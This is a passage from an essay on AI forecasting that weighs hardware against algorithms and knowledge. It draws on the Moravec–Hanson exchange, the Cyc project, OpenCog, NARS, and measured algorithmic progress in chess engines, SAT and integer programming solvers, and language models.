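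Chess was McCarthy's favourite example of computation used in place of understanding. He wrote that a program has to look at about 200 million positions a second to beat a world champion by brute force. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, and one of the commentators on Moravec's 1998 paper cites Moravec's own rating of it as equivalent to about 3 million MIPS on chess. That is 3% of Moravec's figure for the brain, for chess alone. McCarthy expected that once people understood the mechanisms better, they could write human-level chess programs that did far less computation.

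### The exchange between Hanson and Moravec

In March 1998 the economist Robin Hanson put the symbolic researchers' case to Moravec in the published comments on that paper. Moravec's main evidence that hardware determines the pace of AI progress came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, where performance had risen with computing power. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided these subjects because they thought them limited by processing speed, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge their programs had. If they were right about those problems, there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to help.

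Moravec replied that Newell, Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made a giant mistake in thinking they could get full intelligence by skimming off "the conscious surface of human thought." Most human intuition is unconscious, he wrote, and it needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

Hanson then asked whether Moravec agreed that his claim about hardware might not apply to acquiring those terabytes. Moravec didn't answer directly. He conceded that other bottlenecks would become important in an extreme case, such as a few researchers being given 100 teraops overnight, but maintained that computing power was the pacing factor under current conditions.

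Hanson also asked whether progress in AI depends on the typical researcher's computer or the best one available to anybody. If it depends on the typical one, he argued, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which he assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that each researcher starts with 100 MIPS, and that computing power for a given price doubles every year.

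| Researchers | Computing power for each, compared with the starting plan | Year in which each has enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Moravec didn't believe the last plan would work. He thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many contributions depend on luck and a field needs enough "lottery tickets." Hanson replied that the model still had to specify how many trials were needed, what each one cost, and how the number depended on workforce size. If crowding caused no problems, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day hardware became cheap enough.

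Hanson's objection weakens Moravec's evidence. If researchers choose subjects by what they think limits progress in them, those who want fast computers will tend to work on subjects where fast computers help, and their results don't show that fast computers would help elsewhere. But the objection doesn't prove that the other subjects were limited by knowledge, which was only the researchers' impression and had rarely been tested. Moravec explained that AI laboratories lacked supercomputers mainly because they couldn't afford them, but also because McCarthy and others didn't think supercomputers were necessary and taught their students the same.

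Moravec's reply is a claim about what intelligence consists of. It fits what happened in vision, but he offered no measurement to support it. He had also already partly conceded Hanson's point by calling for terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and his own plans gave knowledge a large role. In his 2000 article, he expected later robots to rehearse actions in simulations that included the names, uses and proper places of objects, as well as people's beliefs and goals. He thought building the simulators would take thousands of programmers and many robots gathering experience.

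A prediction in the same article tests his view of the pace. Moravec suggested that perhaps by 2010 there would be broadly competent "universal robots" with 5,000 MIPS, able to do almost any simple chore. Ordinary processors passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but the universal robots had not arrived by then, and the robots people bought for their homes mostly vacuumed floors. However, he did say "perhaps", and his estimate of the computing power needed for a lizard-like mind may have been too low.

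McCarthy wrote in 2007 that Go programs played very badly because nobody understood how people divide a position into parts, study each part and then consider how the parts interact. He called this a scandalous weakness and predicted that research would overcome it. AlphaGo Zero overcame it ten years later, but DeepMind's engineers had not written down how people divide the board. The program learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself. In effect, it used training compute to acquire the rule that cuts 10 options to 3.

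That possibility weakens the distinction between lacking knowledge and lacking computing power, because a program that learns can use more computing power to gain more knowledge. Hanson was right about the methods that symbolic researchers used in 1998, but his claim didn't have to remain true once someone found a better way for programs to learn.

### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, is the largest test of the idea that symbolic systems mainly lack knowledge. Wolfram (2023) writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Cyc was meant to store knowledge about the world as statements of logic and combine them to derive conclusions. Wolfram thinks Lenat at first saw the main problem as searching for correct inferences.

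Lenat's team first planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by hand, then 30,000 more, which would take about 150 person-years in total. They soon decided that the more important facts were the ones an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader knows them. One of their test passages was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To understand it, a program needs to know what death is, that Wellington was alive at the time, and that someone may grieve for an enemy.

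Lenat called this work priming the knowledge pump. He expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn by reading ordinary text, and that when it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would run experiments. In the early 1990s he hoped to reach the break-even point in 1994 or 1995, with about 10 million facts.

By Lenat's own account, the project was well short of that number in 1995. He reported in *CYC* (1995) that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-made axioms, and that Cyc had inferred and stored millions more axioms. Liu collected later figures from talks, press reports and company documents.

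| Year | Assertions in Cyc | What Lenat or his company said |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | Cyc should begin to learn by reading within about ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | It could know as much as a typical person by 2007, with 100 million assertions |
| 2015 | 15 million | The knowledge pump was 95% primed |
| 2021 | more than 25 million | Cyc was in commercial use |

The final total was about 30 million assertions, and Liu estimates that the whole project cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. That is roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion, if a person-year is 2,000 hours.

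The number of assertions is a loose measure of knowledge. An engineer could enter tens of millions of statements to tell Cyc that no mouse is a moose, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 groups of living things. She could instead enter the 10,000 facts about which groups belong to which, plus one rule that two groups share no members unless one is known to contain the other. Cyc could draw the same conclusions either way.

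With that caveat, Cyc's growth supports Hanson. The microprocessors in Moravec's robots went from about 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s to 1,000 in 2000, while Cyc's collection grew by about half between 1995 and 2001. Liu finds that the collection doubled roughly every six years over its whole history, far more slowly than computing power. Faster processors did little to speed up the people who had to decide what Cyc should know and how to express it.

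Storage did not hold Cyc back either. At 100 bytes per assertion, 30 million assertions take up 3 gigabytes, which fits easily in the memory of a home computer. Lenat often claimed that Cyc, running on one server, could work out whether the Space Needle is taller than the Eiffel Tower, while Google's search engine, running on 15,000 servers, only returned pages giving the two heights. He chose the example to make Cyc look good, but it shows that the program could answer some questions with very modest hardware.

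Inference was harder because Cyc needed a language rich enough to express statements about beliefs, intentions and other statements, and no inference engine for such a language can be both complete and certain to finish. Lenat gave up completeness, and engineers added specialised engines that each handled one kind of problem quickly. There were 2 in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100, and each posted intermediate results where the others could use them. By 2007 the team had noticed that Cyc ran faster without its most general engine, which was very slow, and they switched it off for good in 2010. As in the search example, but on a larger scale, the engineers made Cyc faster mostly by giving it knowledge about how to reason.

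In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes its commercial launch through the company Lucid, which was working on a personal assistant and talking to banks. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and Cyc was supposed to give their names along with its chain of reasoning, which neural networks of the time couldn't provide.

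But Cyc never began to learn by itself. Lenat had once put the break-even point at 10 million facts. Cyc reached three times that number, yet in 2023 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked each new axiom by hand. Liu concludes that the project failed, and that its known commercial uses were much like those of ordinary expert systems and database tools. Defenders can reply that the company released too little for anyone to judge. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. The company was profitable, so some customers evidently found Cyc useful. But none of this is evidence of general intelligence, and one would expect some evidence after nearly 40 years of work.

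At the end, Lenat named language as the obstacle. By around 2000, Cyc could turn its own statements into stiff English, but it couldn't reliably turn English into its own statements. In a 2006 test of a system that combined several parsing methods with checks by Cyc, about half of the translations were correct. Lenat had expected common sense to solve this problem, since a reader needs it to tell a pen that holds ink from a pen that holds sheep. Cyc had more common-sense statements than any other program, but it still couldn't read English reliably.

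This partly supports Moravec. People understand speech without knowing how they do it, so understanding speech belongs to the unconscious part of thought that he said symbolic AI had skipped. The programs that eventually handled ordinary language well were neural networks trained with a great deal of computation. Lenat and Marcus accepted that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding language, and hoped that such programs could translate text into Cyc's logic. Liu estimates that training a large language model cost about $100 million, which is comparable to what Lenat's backers spent on Cyc. By the 2020s, that amount could have bought a lot of knowledge, but only if it was spent on computation instead of on people writing axioms.

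Cyc therefore counts against Lenat's claim that knowledge entered by hand would be enough, and against Moravec's claim that faster machines set the pace for every kind of AI. McCarthy called Cyc's facts "large but spotty" and thought that common sense still needed new ideas. Cyc doesn't test his view very well, because almost any failure can be explained by saying that the ideas are still missing. Evidence would count against his view only if more hardware let a program succeed without new ideas. The success of language models comes close to that, although people also had to invent better networks and training methods.

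### OpenCog and NARS

Other researchers have kept looking for an AGI design that is neither a copy of the brain nor a single large neural network. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel launched OpenCog as an open-source project in 2008. It stores knowledge in a network of symbols whose links can have probabilities as well as meanings. Several programs read and change this network. One reasons with uncertain statements, another evolves small programs by trial and error, and a third prioritizes parts of the network for processing.

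Goertzel calls the intended effect cognitive synergy. When one method faces too many options, another should narrow them down. For example, the evolutionary program might find a pattern that the reasoner can use to pick out which three of ten inferences are worth trying. How much hardware OpenCog needs therefore depends on how well its parts work together, and this can't be worked out from the size of any one part, let alone from the number of neurons in a brain.

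In a 2007 response to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, Goertzel agreed that copying the brain was a credible route to AGI but thought a different kind of design might get there first. If so, a date based on Kurzweil's figure for emulation would be too late. In a 2006 talk, Goertzel had argued that a positive singularity, a burst of progress driven by AI more intelligent than people, was possible within ten years if people really tried. He evidently didn't think they had to wait for much better computers. The ten years passed without an AGI, but his forecast depended on an effort that never took place on the scale he wanted.

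The first version of OpenCog ran on ordinary computers and servers. Its developers used it to control animals in virtual worlds and for part of the conversation of a humanoid robot called Sophia. Problems with scaling it up were one reason for a complete redesign, OpenCog Hyperon, which was first released publicly in 2024. Hyperon has a new programming language and a knowledge network that can be spread over many machines. So the designers in Goertzel's programme also came to want more hardware, although they hoped to use it differently from the builders of neural networks. Neither version has come close to matching the range of human abilities.

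NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, takes a more unusual approach to hardware by requiring that it be limited. Its designer, Pei Wang of Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system must have fixed processing power and memory, cope with tasks that arrive at any moment, and accept tasks whose content its designers never foresaw. A program that answered every question perfectly because it had unlimited time would not be intelligent by this definition.

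Because NARS never has all the evidence, it attaches two numbers to each belief. If *w* is the amount of evidence it has for and against a statement, and *w⁺* is the part in favour, then:

- frequency = *w⁺* / *w*
- confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*), where *k* is a constant, usually 1

Given ten birds, nine of which fly, NARS would assign the statement "birds fly" a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. Given a single bird that flies, it would assign a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. New evidence can always change either number.

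NARS also avoids having to finish a search. It gives each task and belief a priority and is more likely to pick high-priority ones to combine. Each inference it draws is small and takes a roughly fixed amount of time. When memory is full, it forgets the items with the lowest priority. It answers a question with the best answer it has found so far, and may give a better one later. The 10 billion paths in the earlier example would not make NARS freeze, but it might never find the right path.

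A program designed this way has no particular speed at which it starts to work. On a slower computer, it makes fewer inferences before it has to act, so its decisions get gradually worse. Wang's definition doesn't specify how fast it must run to perform as well as a person, and a brain-based estimate gives that speed only if NARS uses each operation about as well as the brain does.

Versions of NARS run on ordinary personal computers and small robots. They have learned simple video games such as *Pong* and controlled robots in simple settings, but no version has come close to human performance across a wide range of tasks. These results can't show whether the design lacks computing power, knowledge or some other idea. To find out whether computing power is the problem, researchers would have to run the same program on much larger machines, give it much more experience, and see whether it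 kept improving.

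## How much better algorithms have been worth against faster hardware

McCarthy thought AI needed better ideas, while Moravec thought it needed faster computers. For a few tasks, researchers can measure how much better algorithms and faster hardware have each contributed, because some old programs and old computers still work. They run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old computer, and see which pair does better. The results also indicate how much less hardware the same task can need when only the algorithm changes. A brain-based estimate for a machine of unknown design has to allow for differences of that size.

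Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a careful version of this test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered prizes of up to $10,000 for running it. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation complicates the test because a program from 1995 may gain little from a thousand times more computing power, and a program from 2020 may need more memory than a 1995 computer had.

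Christiano therefore wanted to measure both how little computation the new program needs to beat the old one on the old one's usual hardware, and how much the old program needs to beat the new one on the new one's usual hardware. In his hypothetical example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to win. Better software would then be worth a factor of 100 by the first measurement and 10,000 by the second.

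### Chess

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue, which had only narrowly beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at 3 million MIPS, or about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Kasparov would then have brought about 3 million MIPS to the game, so the match should have been close. Moravec attributed the rise of computer chess to a handful of good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

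His check works only if Deep Blue used about as little computation as chess at that level requires. A forum contributor called Hippke tested this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) with Stockfish 8, a program that searches ahead without a neural network. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slowed-down copies of it and some older programs, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess. A player who is rated *D* points above an opponent should score:

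expected share of points = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the available game points. Hippke found that the chess program Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), slightly less than the 70 MIPS a 486 home computer from 1994 could do.

That is 44,000 times less than Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. If we repeat his calculation with Stockfish, Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of about one part in 1.5 million. Moravec had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so he could have plausibly explained almost any result. The match is therefore very weak evidence for his estimate of the brain.

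The factor of 44,000 is only a rough guide, because Moravec and Hippke measured different things. Moravec estimated how powerful a general-purpose computer would have to be to imitate Deep Blue's special chips. Hippke gave Stockfish the same amount of memory at every speed, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. When he compared Stockfish with the leading programs of each period, the largest gain was a factor of 100 to 1,000, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gain was smaller on 386-generation computers, because a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm.

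A 486 had enough compute to run Stockfish, but someone who owned one in 1994 might not have had enough to develop it. Christiano points out that developers got some of the knowledge in modern chess programs by having large computers play or study huge numbers of games.

Christiano then asked for the opposite test, running an old program on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tried Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had been among the strongest from 1980 to 2005. It lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, so he couldn't tell how far behind it was. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good home processors became about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. Better software was therefore worth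 about five doublings of computing power, and faster hardware about three. Hippke tested only fast games, and Stockfish had begun using a neural network to judge positions by 2021, so part of the gain came from a change of design.

In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano used Hippke's graphs to estimate how much modern software or modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning the 1995 computer chess championship. With modern software, a competitor could have won while spending about 50 times less on computing power than the winner did. Modern hardware would have reduced that spending by a factor of far more than 1,000. Christiano concluded that, by this measure, software progress had been several times less important than hardware progress, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

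But when he asked what it would take to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looked far more important than hardware, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance."

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggested a simple formula for this reversal. Judging by eye from the graph, and ignoring constants, he wrote:

Elo = log(log(compute)) + *t*

where *t* is time and better software adds a fixed amount each year. If compute grows exponentially, log(compute) is proportional to *t*, so hardware adds log(*t*) and its yearly contribution is 1/*t*. It starts out larger than the contribution from software and ends up smaller. Steiner's formula is only a sketch, but it explains how both of Christiano's answers can be right. It also explains why a steep fall in the price of computing doesn't prove that hardware caused most of the progress.

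AGI requires a level of performance that old programs have never reached. Forecasting it therefore resembles Christiano's question about 2015 more than his question about 1995, so we shouldn't assume that more hardware could make up for the wrong method.

### What a narrow task can prove

In 2018 Christiano said that a program with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than a person. Byrnes quotes this remark in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and checks it against a honey bee. He thinks a neural network with fewer than 50 million connection strengths can play superhuman chess, while a bee has perhaps a billion synapses. On these figures, the chess program is at least 20 times smaller.

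This comparison is about size, not speed. Whether chess takes less computing power than an insect has depends on whose estimate of the insect we accept. Moravec rated an insect at about 1 MIPS, so the 68 MIPS that Stockfish needs to match Kasparov equals about 68 insects. But if a bee's synapses receive spikes as often as Carlsmith assumes for people, his method gives the bee 10⁸ to 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is more than Stockfish needs.

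Chess shows that a machine can do something that takes a person's full concentration without having hardware like a person's, so one possible argument for brain-based estimates fails. It is also good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that recent human skills make poor use of the brain.

Chess is much weaker evidence of how much hardware a general system needs, for two reasons. An AGI has to do every kind of intellectual work, including whatever the brain does efficiently, so its hardware has to be fast enough for the most demanding task. Also, Stockfish's programmers had already told it how the pieces move, what counts as winning and how to search. A computer could store a thousand narrow programs and run them one at a time at 68 MIPS, but it would have no program for a new task. Christiano said that science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, though nobody knows how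 much better. He thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, could outcompete people.

Chess may also be an unusual case of software progress. One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that chess programs have improved by slowly accumulating tricks that work only for chess. The reader argued that in some other fields a single discovery has cut the computation needed by a factor of 10²⁰, while in others people found the right method early and nearly all later progress came from faster computers. Christiano admitted that chess isn't the most relevant subject for future AI. He chose it because it has a long history and unusually clear measurements.

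### Solvers for logic and planning

Symbolic programs for general reasoning problems are a test case closer to the dispute about AGI. One such problem, which McCarthy mentioned, is SAT (satisfiability), or deciding whether a set of statements in simple logic can all be true. Checking every combination of true and false is infeasible even for 100 basic facts, but modern SAT solvers often handle problems with many more.

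*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares old programs on new hardware with new programs on old hardware. Three programs from 1996 to 2003 ran on a computer from 2019, and three programs from 2016 to 2019 ran on a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999. Each program got 200 problems, 15 minutes per problem and 512 megabytes of memory. Fichte and colleagues also ran the old programs on the old computer and the new programs on the new one. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

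| Programs | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new programs on the old computer won 94 to 80. If a team gets credit for every problem that at least one of its programs solved, the teams tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

Starting from 53 problems solved, new programs alone add 41 and a new computer alone adds 27, for a total of 68, but changing both adds 138. About half of the improvement appears only when the new programs run on the new computer, so it can't be credited to either one alone. For example, the program that had won a major solver competition in 2019 solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it too closely to modern machines.

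The contest favours the newer programs, because its problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012 and developers had often used them to tune their solvers. The number of problems solved also can't be converted into a factor of computing power, because the unsolved ones might need twice as much time or a trillion times as much.

The largest improvement in solvers came from a change in how they search. An older method, called DPLL, guesses that some fact is true or false, works out the consequences, and goes back to try something else when it finds a contradiction. Newer solvers also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and record a statement that forbids that combination, which shortens the rest of the search. For example, if a solver finds that the problem's statements can't all be true when A is true and B is false, it adds "A is false or B is true" to them. With 100 facts,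 this addition rules out a quarter of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations.

Fichte and colleagues also ran plain versions of both methods, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written without tricks for particular hardware. The DPLL program solved 6 of the 200 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress did not help it. The program that learns from contradictions solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Newer hardware could still make up for the weaker method in some cases. When Knuth's DPLL program simplified each problem before starting, it solved 45 on the new computer, more than the 31 the learning program solved on the old one.

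Integer programming gives larger numbers. It involves finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send on each route. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) reports a test of twelve successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on the same problems and computers. Multiplying the gains from version to version gives a software speedup of 580,000 times between 1991 and 2013. Hardware became about 320,000 times faster between 1993 and 2013. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) extends both series to 2015 and gives 780,000 for software and 570,000 for hardware, for a combined speedup of about 450 billion.

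*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a similar trend on 1,892 problems. On fixed hardware, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of nearly 700,000 times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because these comparisons rely on versions of the same few commercial programs.

Much of the gain came from mathematics. A solver usually begins by ignoring the requirement for whole numbers, which makes the problem much easier, and then tries to get rid of any fractions in the answer. A "cutting plane" is an extra constraint that removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. For example, if 2*x* + 2*y* can't be more than 5, and *x* and *y* are whole numbers, then *x* + *y* can't be more than 2. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that the solver CPLEX became almost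 ten times faster in a single release when its developers added cutting planes and some supporting features. A chart of the solver's history labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog", because mathematicians had worked out much of the theory well before the developers added it to the product.

An estimate of the hardware needed for a typical planning problem, based on the best program of 1991, would have been several hundred thousand times too high for 2013. The newer programs were still symbolic solvers, so an estimate based on one program can be badly wrong even for later programs of the same general design. For comparison, the central estimates of the computing power needed for the brain's tasks differ only by a factor of about 1,000.

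Algorithms for SAT and integer programming may have improved more than most. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison by Thorsten Koch and others of planning solvers from about 2001 and 2020. Algorithms kept improving rapidly over that period and made more problems solvable, while hardware gains stalled. But the paper also cites a survey of many families of algorithms, in which only 30% to 43% had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size. SAT and integer programming attracted decades of work because they were useful and the work kept producing results.

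These solvers also start with a problem that a person has already stated exactly. They don't have to work out what a sentence means or decide which facts matter, the tasks at which Cyc failed. We can learn from their progress how much computation better search can save, but not how much of general intelligence is search.

### Neural networks

Neural networks have also become more efficient to train. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading method for recognising images. It fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have become about 11 times faster over the same period.

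The estimates for language models are much higher. Ho and colleagues put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000 times, so the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two other estimates, with halving times of 6 and 7.5 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithms improve by 2 to 6 times a year, while the compute used for the largest training runs grows about 5 times a year. On these numbers, better methods and more computation have contributed about equally.

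Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Even after including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could explain a factor of only about 76.

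Gundlach and colleagues found most of what was missing by varying the amount of compute. Their oldest baseline was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece at a time while updating a running memory. Since 2017, developers have mostly replaced it with the transformer, which can relate all the pieces of a passage to one another at once. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a low level of performance to 29 at a higher one, and they calculate that it was about 77 at the amounts of compute typical of 2017.

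A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose each network's error, above some minimum that no network can beat, falls as a power of its training compute:

- LSTM: error = *a* × *C*^(−α)
- transformer: error = *b* × *C*^(−β), with β larger than α

If we set the errors equal and solve for the compute each network needs, we find that the transformer's advantage changes with scale, in proportion to *C*^(1 − α/β). With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, for example, the advantage grows as *C*^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes it about four times as large.

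Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical compute budget for 2023, and estimate a total gain of about a factor of 3,360. The change to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes only 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they expect from ten years of hardware progress.

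The factor of 352 is uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million connection strengths, and 10²² FLOP is about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin, so a small error in an exponent would change the result a lot. Researchers have also spent far less effort on finding the best way to scale up LSTMs, which may make the older design look worse than it is. Gundlach and colleagues found that scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference in exponents were 25% larger or smaller.

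The rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a method that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. Compared with an LSTM, these transformers become 63% more efficient each year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so their rate of improvement is zero. A forecaster who extends the 63% rate into the future assumes either that growing compute budgets will keep widening the gap over LSTMs or that someone will invent another design that is as large an advance as the transformer was in 2017.

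Other work also suggests that progress came mainly from compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Differences between developers were larger, and some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. The low figure for shared improvements fits Gundlach's account if nearly all the models compared were transformers, because the most valuable change, the switch to transformers, had already happened.

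*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts different models on a common scale of ability and estimates how much ability improves each year at a fixed amount of training compute. The estimates run from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. This sixteenfold range is a poor basis for precise forecasts, even about the kind of system that people have measured most.

Better data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares changes in models between 2019 and 2025 with changes in training text. The early text was about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections are far larger, and developers filter them by predicting what will improve a model. Patel and Han write that, on a naive reading of their results, better data produced most of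 the progress from 2019 to 2024. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) defends a similar view, though it reports signs that true algorithmic improvements have begun to contribute more.

If that is right, part of the measured efficiency gain is a gain in knowledge, which fits Lenat's view that competence comes mainly from knowledge. The gains would also be hard to transfer to another design. A symbolic system can't use a better way of dividing compute between a network's size and the amount of text it is trained on, and it can use well-chosen web text only if it can read.

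### The bitter lesson

Hippke summarises the AI researcher Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* as claiming that, in the history of AI, growth in computation has been worth orders of magnitude and clever algorithms a factor of two or less. Hippke's chess results refute that version of the claim, and the integer programming results refute it even more thoroughly.

But one commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue draws the lesson that methods that use more computation will beat methods in which people hard-code their knowledge. This is closer to Sutton's argument and much easier to defend. The success of AlphaGo Zero and the slow growth of Cyc both fit it.

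People often complain that the lesson undervalues human ideas, and the evidence partly supports them, because faster hardware helps only programs that can use it, and finding such programs takes ideas. People had to invent the transformer before anyone could benefit from training one with 10²² FLOP. A new computer did not help Knuth's DPLL program until the program had a better method.

The lesson counts against symbolic systems that need people to enter their knowledge by hand, such as MYCIN and most of Cyc, but it doesn't favour neural networks over symbolic systems as such. A SAT solver that learns from contradictions is symbolic, and it turns additional computation into additional knowledge without help from its programmer. Cutting planes work on any integer programming problem, whatever its subject. The lesson would also favour a symbolic AGI that could acquire its own knowledge.

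### Can enough computation rescue an old method?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, defended the importance of hardware in another comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that progress depends on computation, human research and time. Computation has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour has grown by only a few. More computation also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better software. So he thought forecasters who predict progress from its inputs should give computation the most weight.

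Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied that slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in algorithms. She argued that the amount of labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so even a constant number of researchers would keep producing better ones. Shulman answered that other evidence, including Hippke's chess experiments and the effects of sudden changes in hardware, tended to show hardware driving more of the progress, particularly if software that hardware made possible is counted as part of hardware's contribution.

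Kosoy then asked whether this could pass some obvious tests. Could alpha-beta pruning, the classic method of searching for chess moves, match AlphaGo at Go with any reasonable advantage in computation? Could support vector machines, an older way of learning from data, match the best image classifiers with the same training data and unlimited computation? Could a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions, ever compete with GPT-3?

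An older algorithm can fail these tests because it needs too much computation or because it can't make use of more. Alpha-beta pruning could in principle play perfect Go, since the game has a finite number of positions, but there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of them, too many to search in practice. ELIZA couldn't compete with GPT-3 on any computer, because it has no way to use the extra computing time. A reader of Christiano's chess proposal pointed out that KataGo, a neural network program, plays strong amateur Go on a single processor core without searching ahead, and that the older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters.

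Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, suggested a model that is compatible with both sides. In his model, each algorithm has a range of computation within which more computation helps, and returns fall steeply above that range. Old and new algorithms perform similarly within the old algorithms' range. The main benefit of a new algorithm is a wider range, which lets performance keep rising with computation as it did before. The model fits Christiano's two answers about chess, Knuth's SAT programs and the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs.

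Kosoy pointed out that if people always find a good algorithm soon after they have the hardware for it, the brain's computing power is an upper bound on what they will need to match it. They would match the brain when they reach its computing power if it uses the best algorithm, and sooner if it doesn't. But she found it suspicious that the relationship between computation and performance should stay smooth across completely different algorithms. In a footnote, she added that the argument also assumes evolution didn't find a kind of algorithm that people can't discover. No measurements from chess, logic or language models show whether that is true.

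## How much computation hybrid systems use

A brain-based estimate is hard to apply even to the neural network in a hybrid system. The estimate covers everything a brain does, including step-by-step reasoning, and nobody knows what share of it corresponds to the work that a hybrid leaves to its network. Competition geometry is the best place to see how much computation real hybrids use. Since 2024, several teams have combined networks and rules in different proportions and tested their systems on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students.

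### Two costs that depend on each other

Many hybrids work by trial and error. The network suggests something to try, and the symbolic component works out whether it solves the problem. If it doesn't, the network suggests something else. The computation for one problem is then:

total = number of attempts × (network cost per attempt + symbolic cost per attempt)

Dividing the total by the time allowed gives the running compute.

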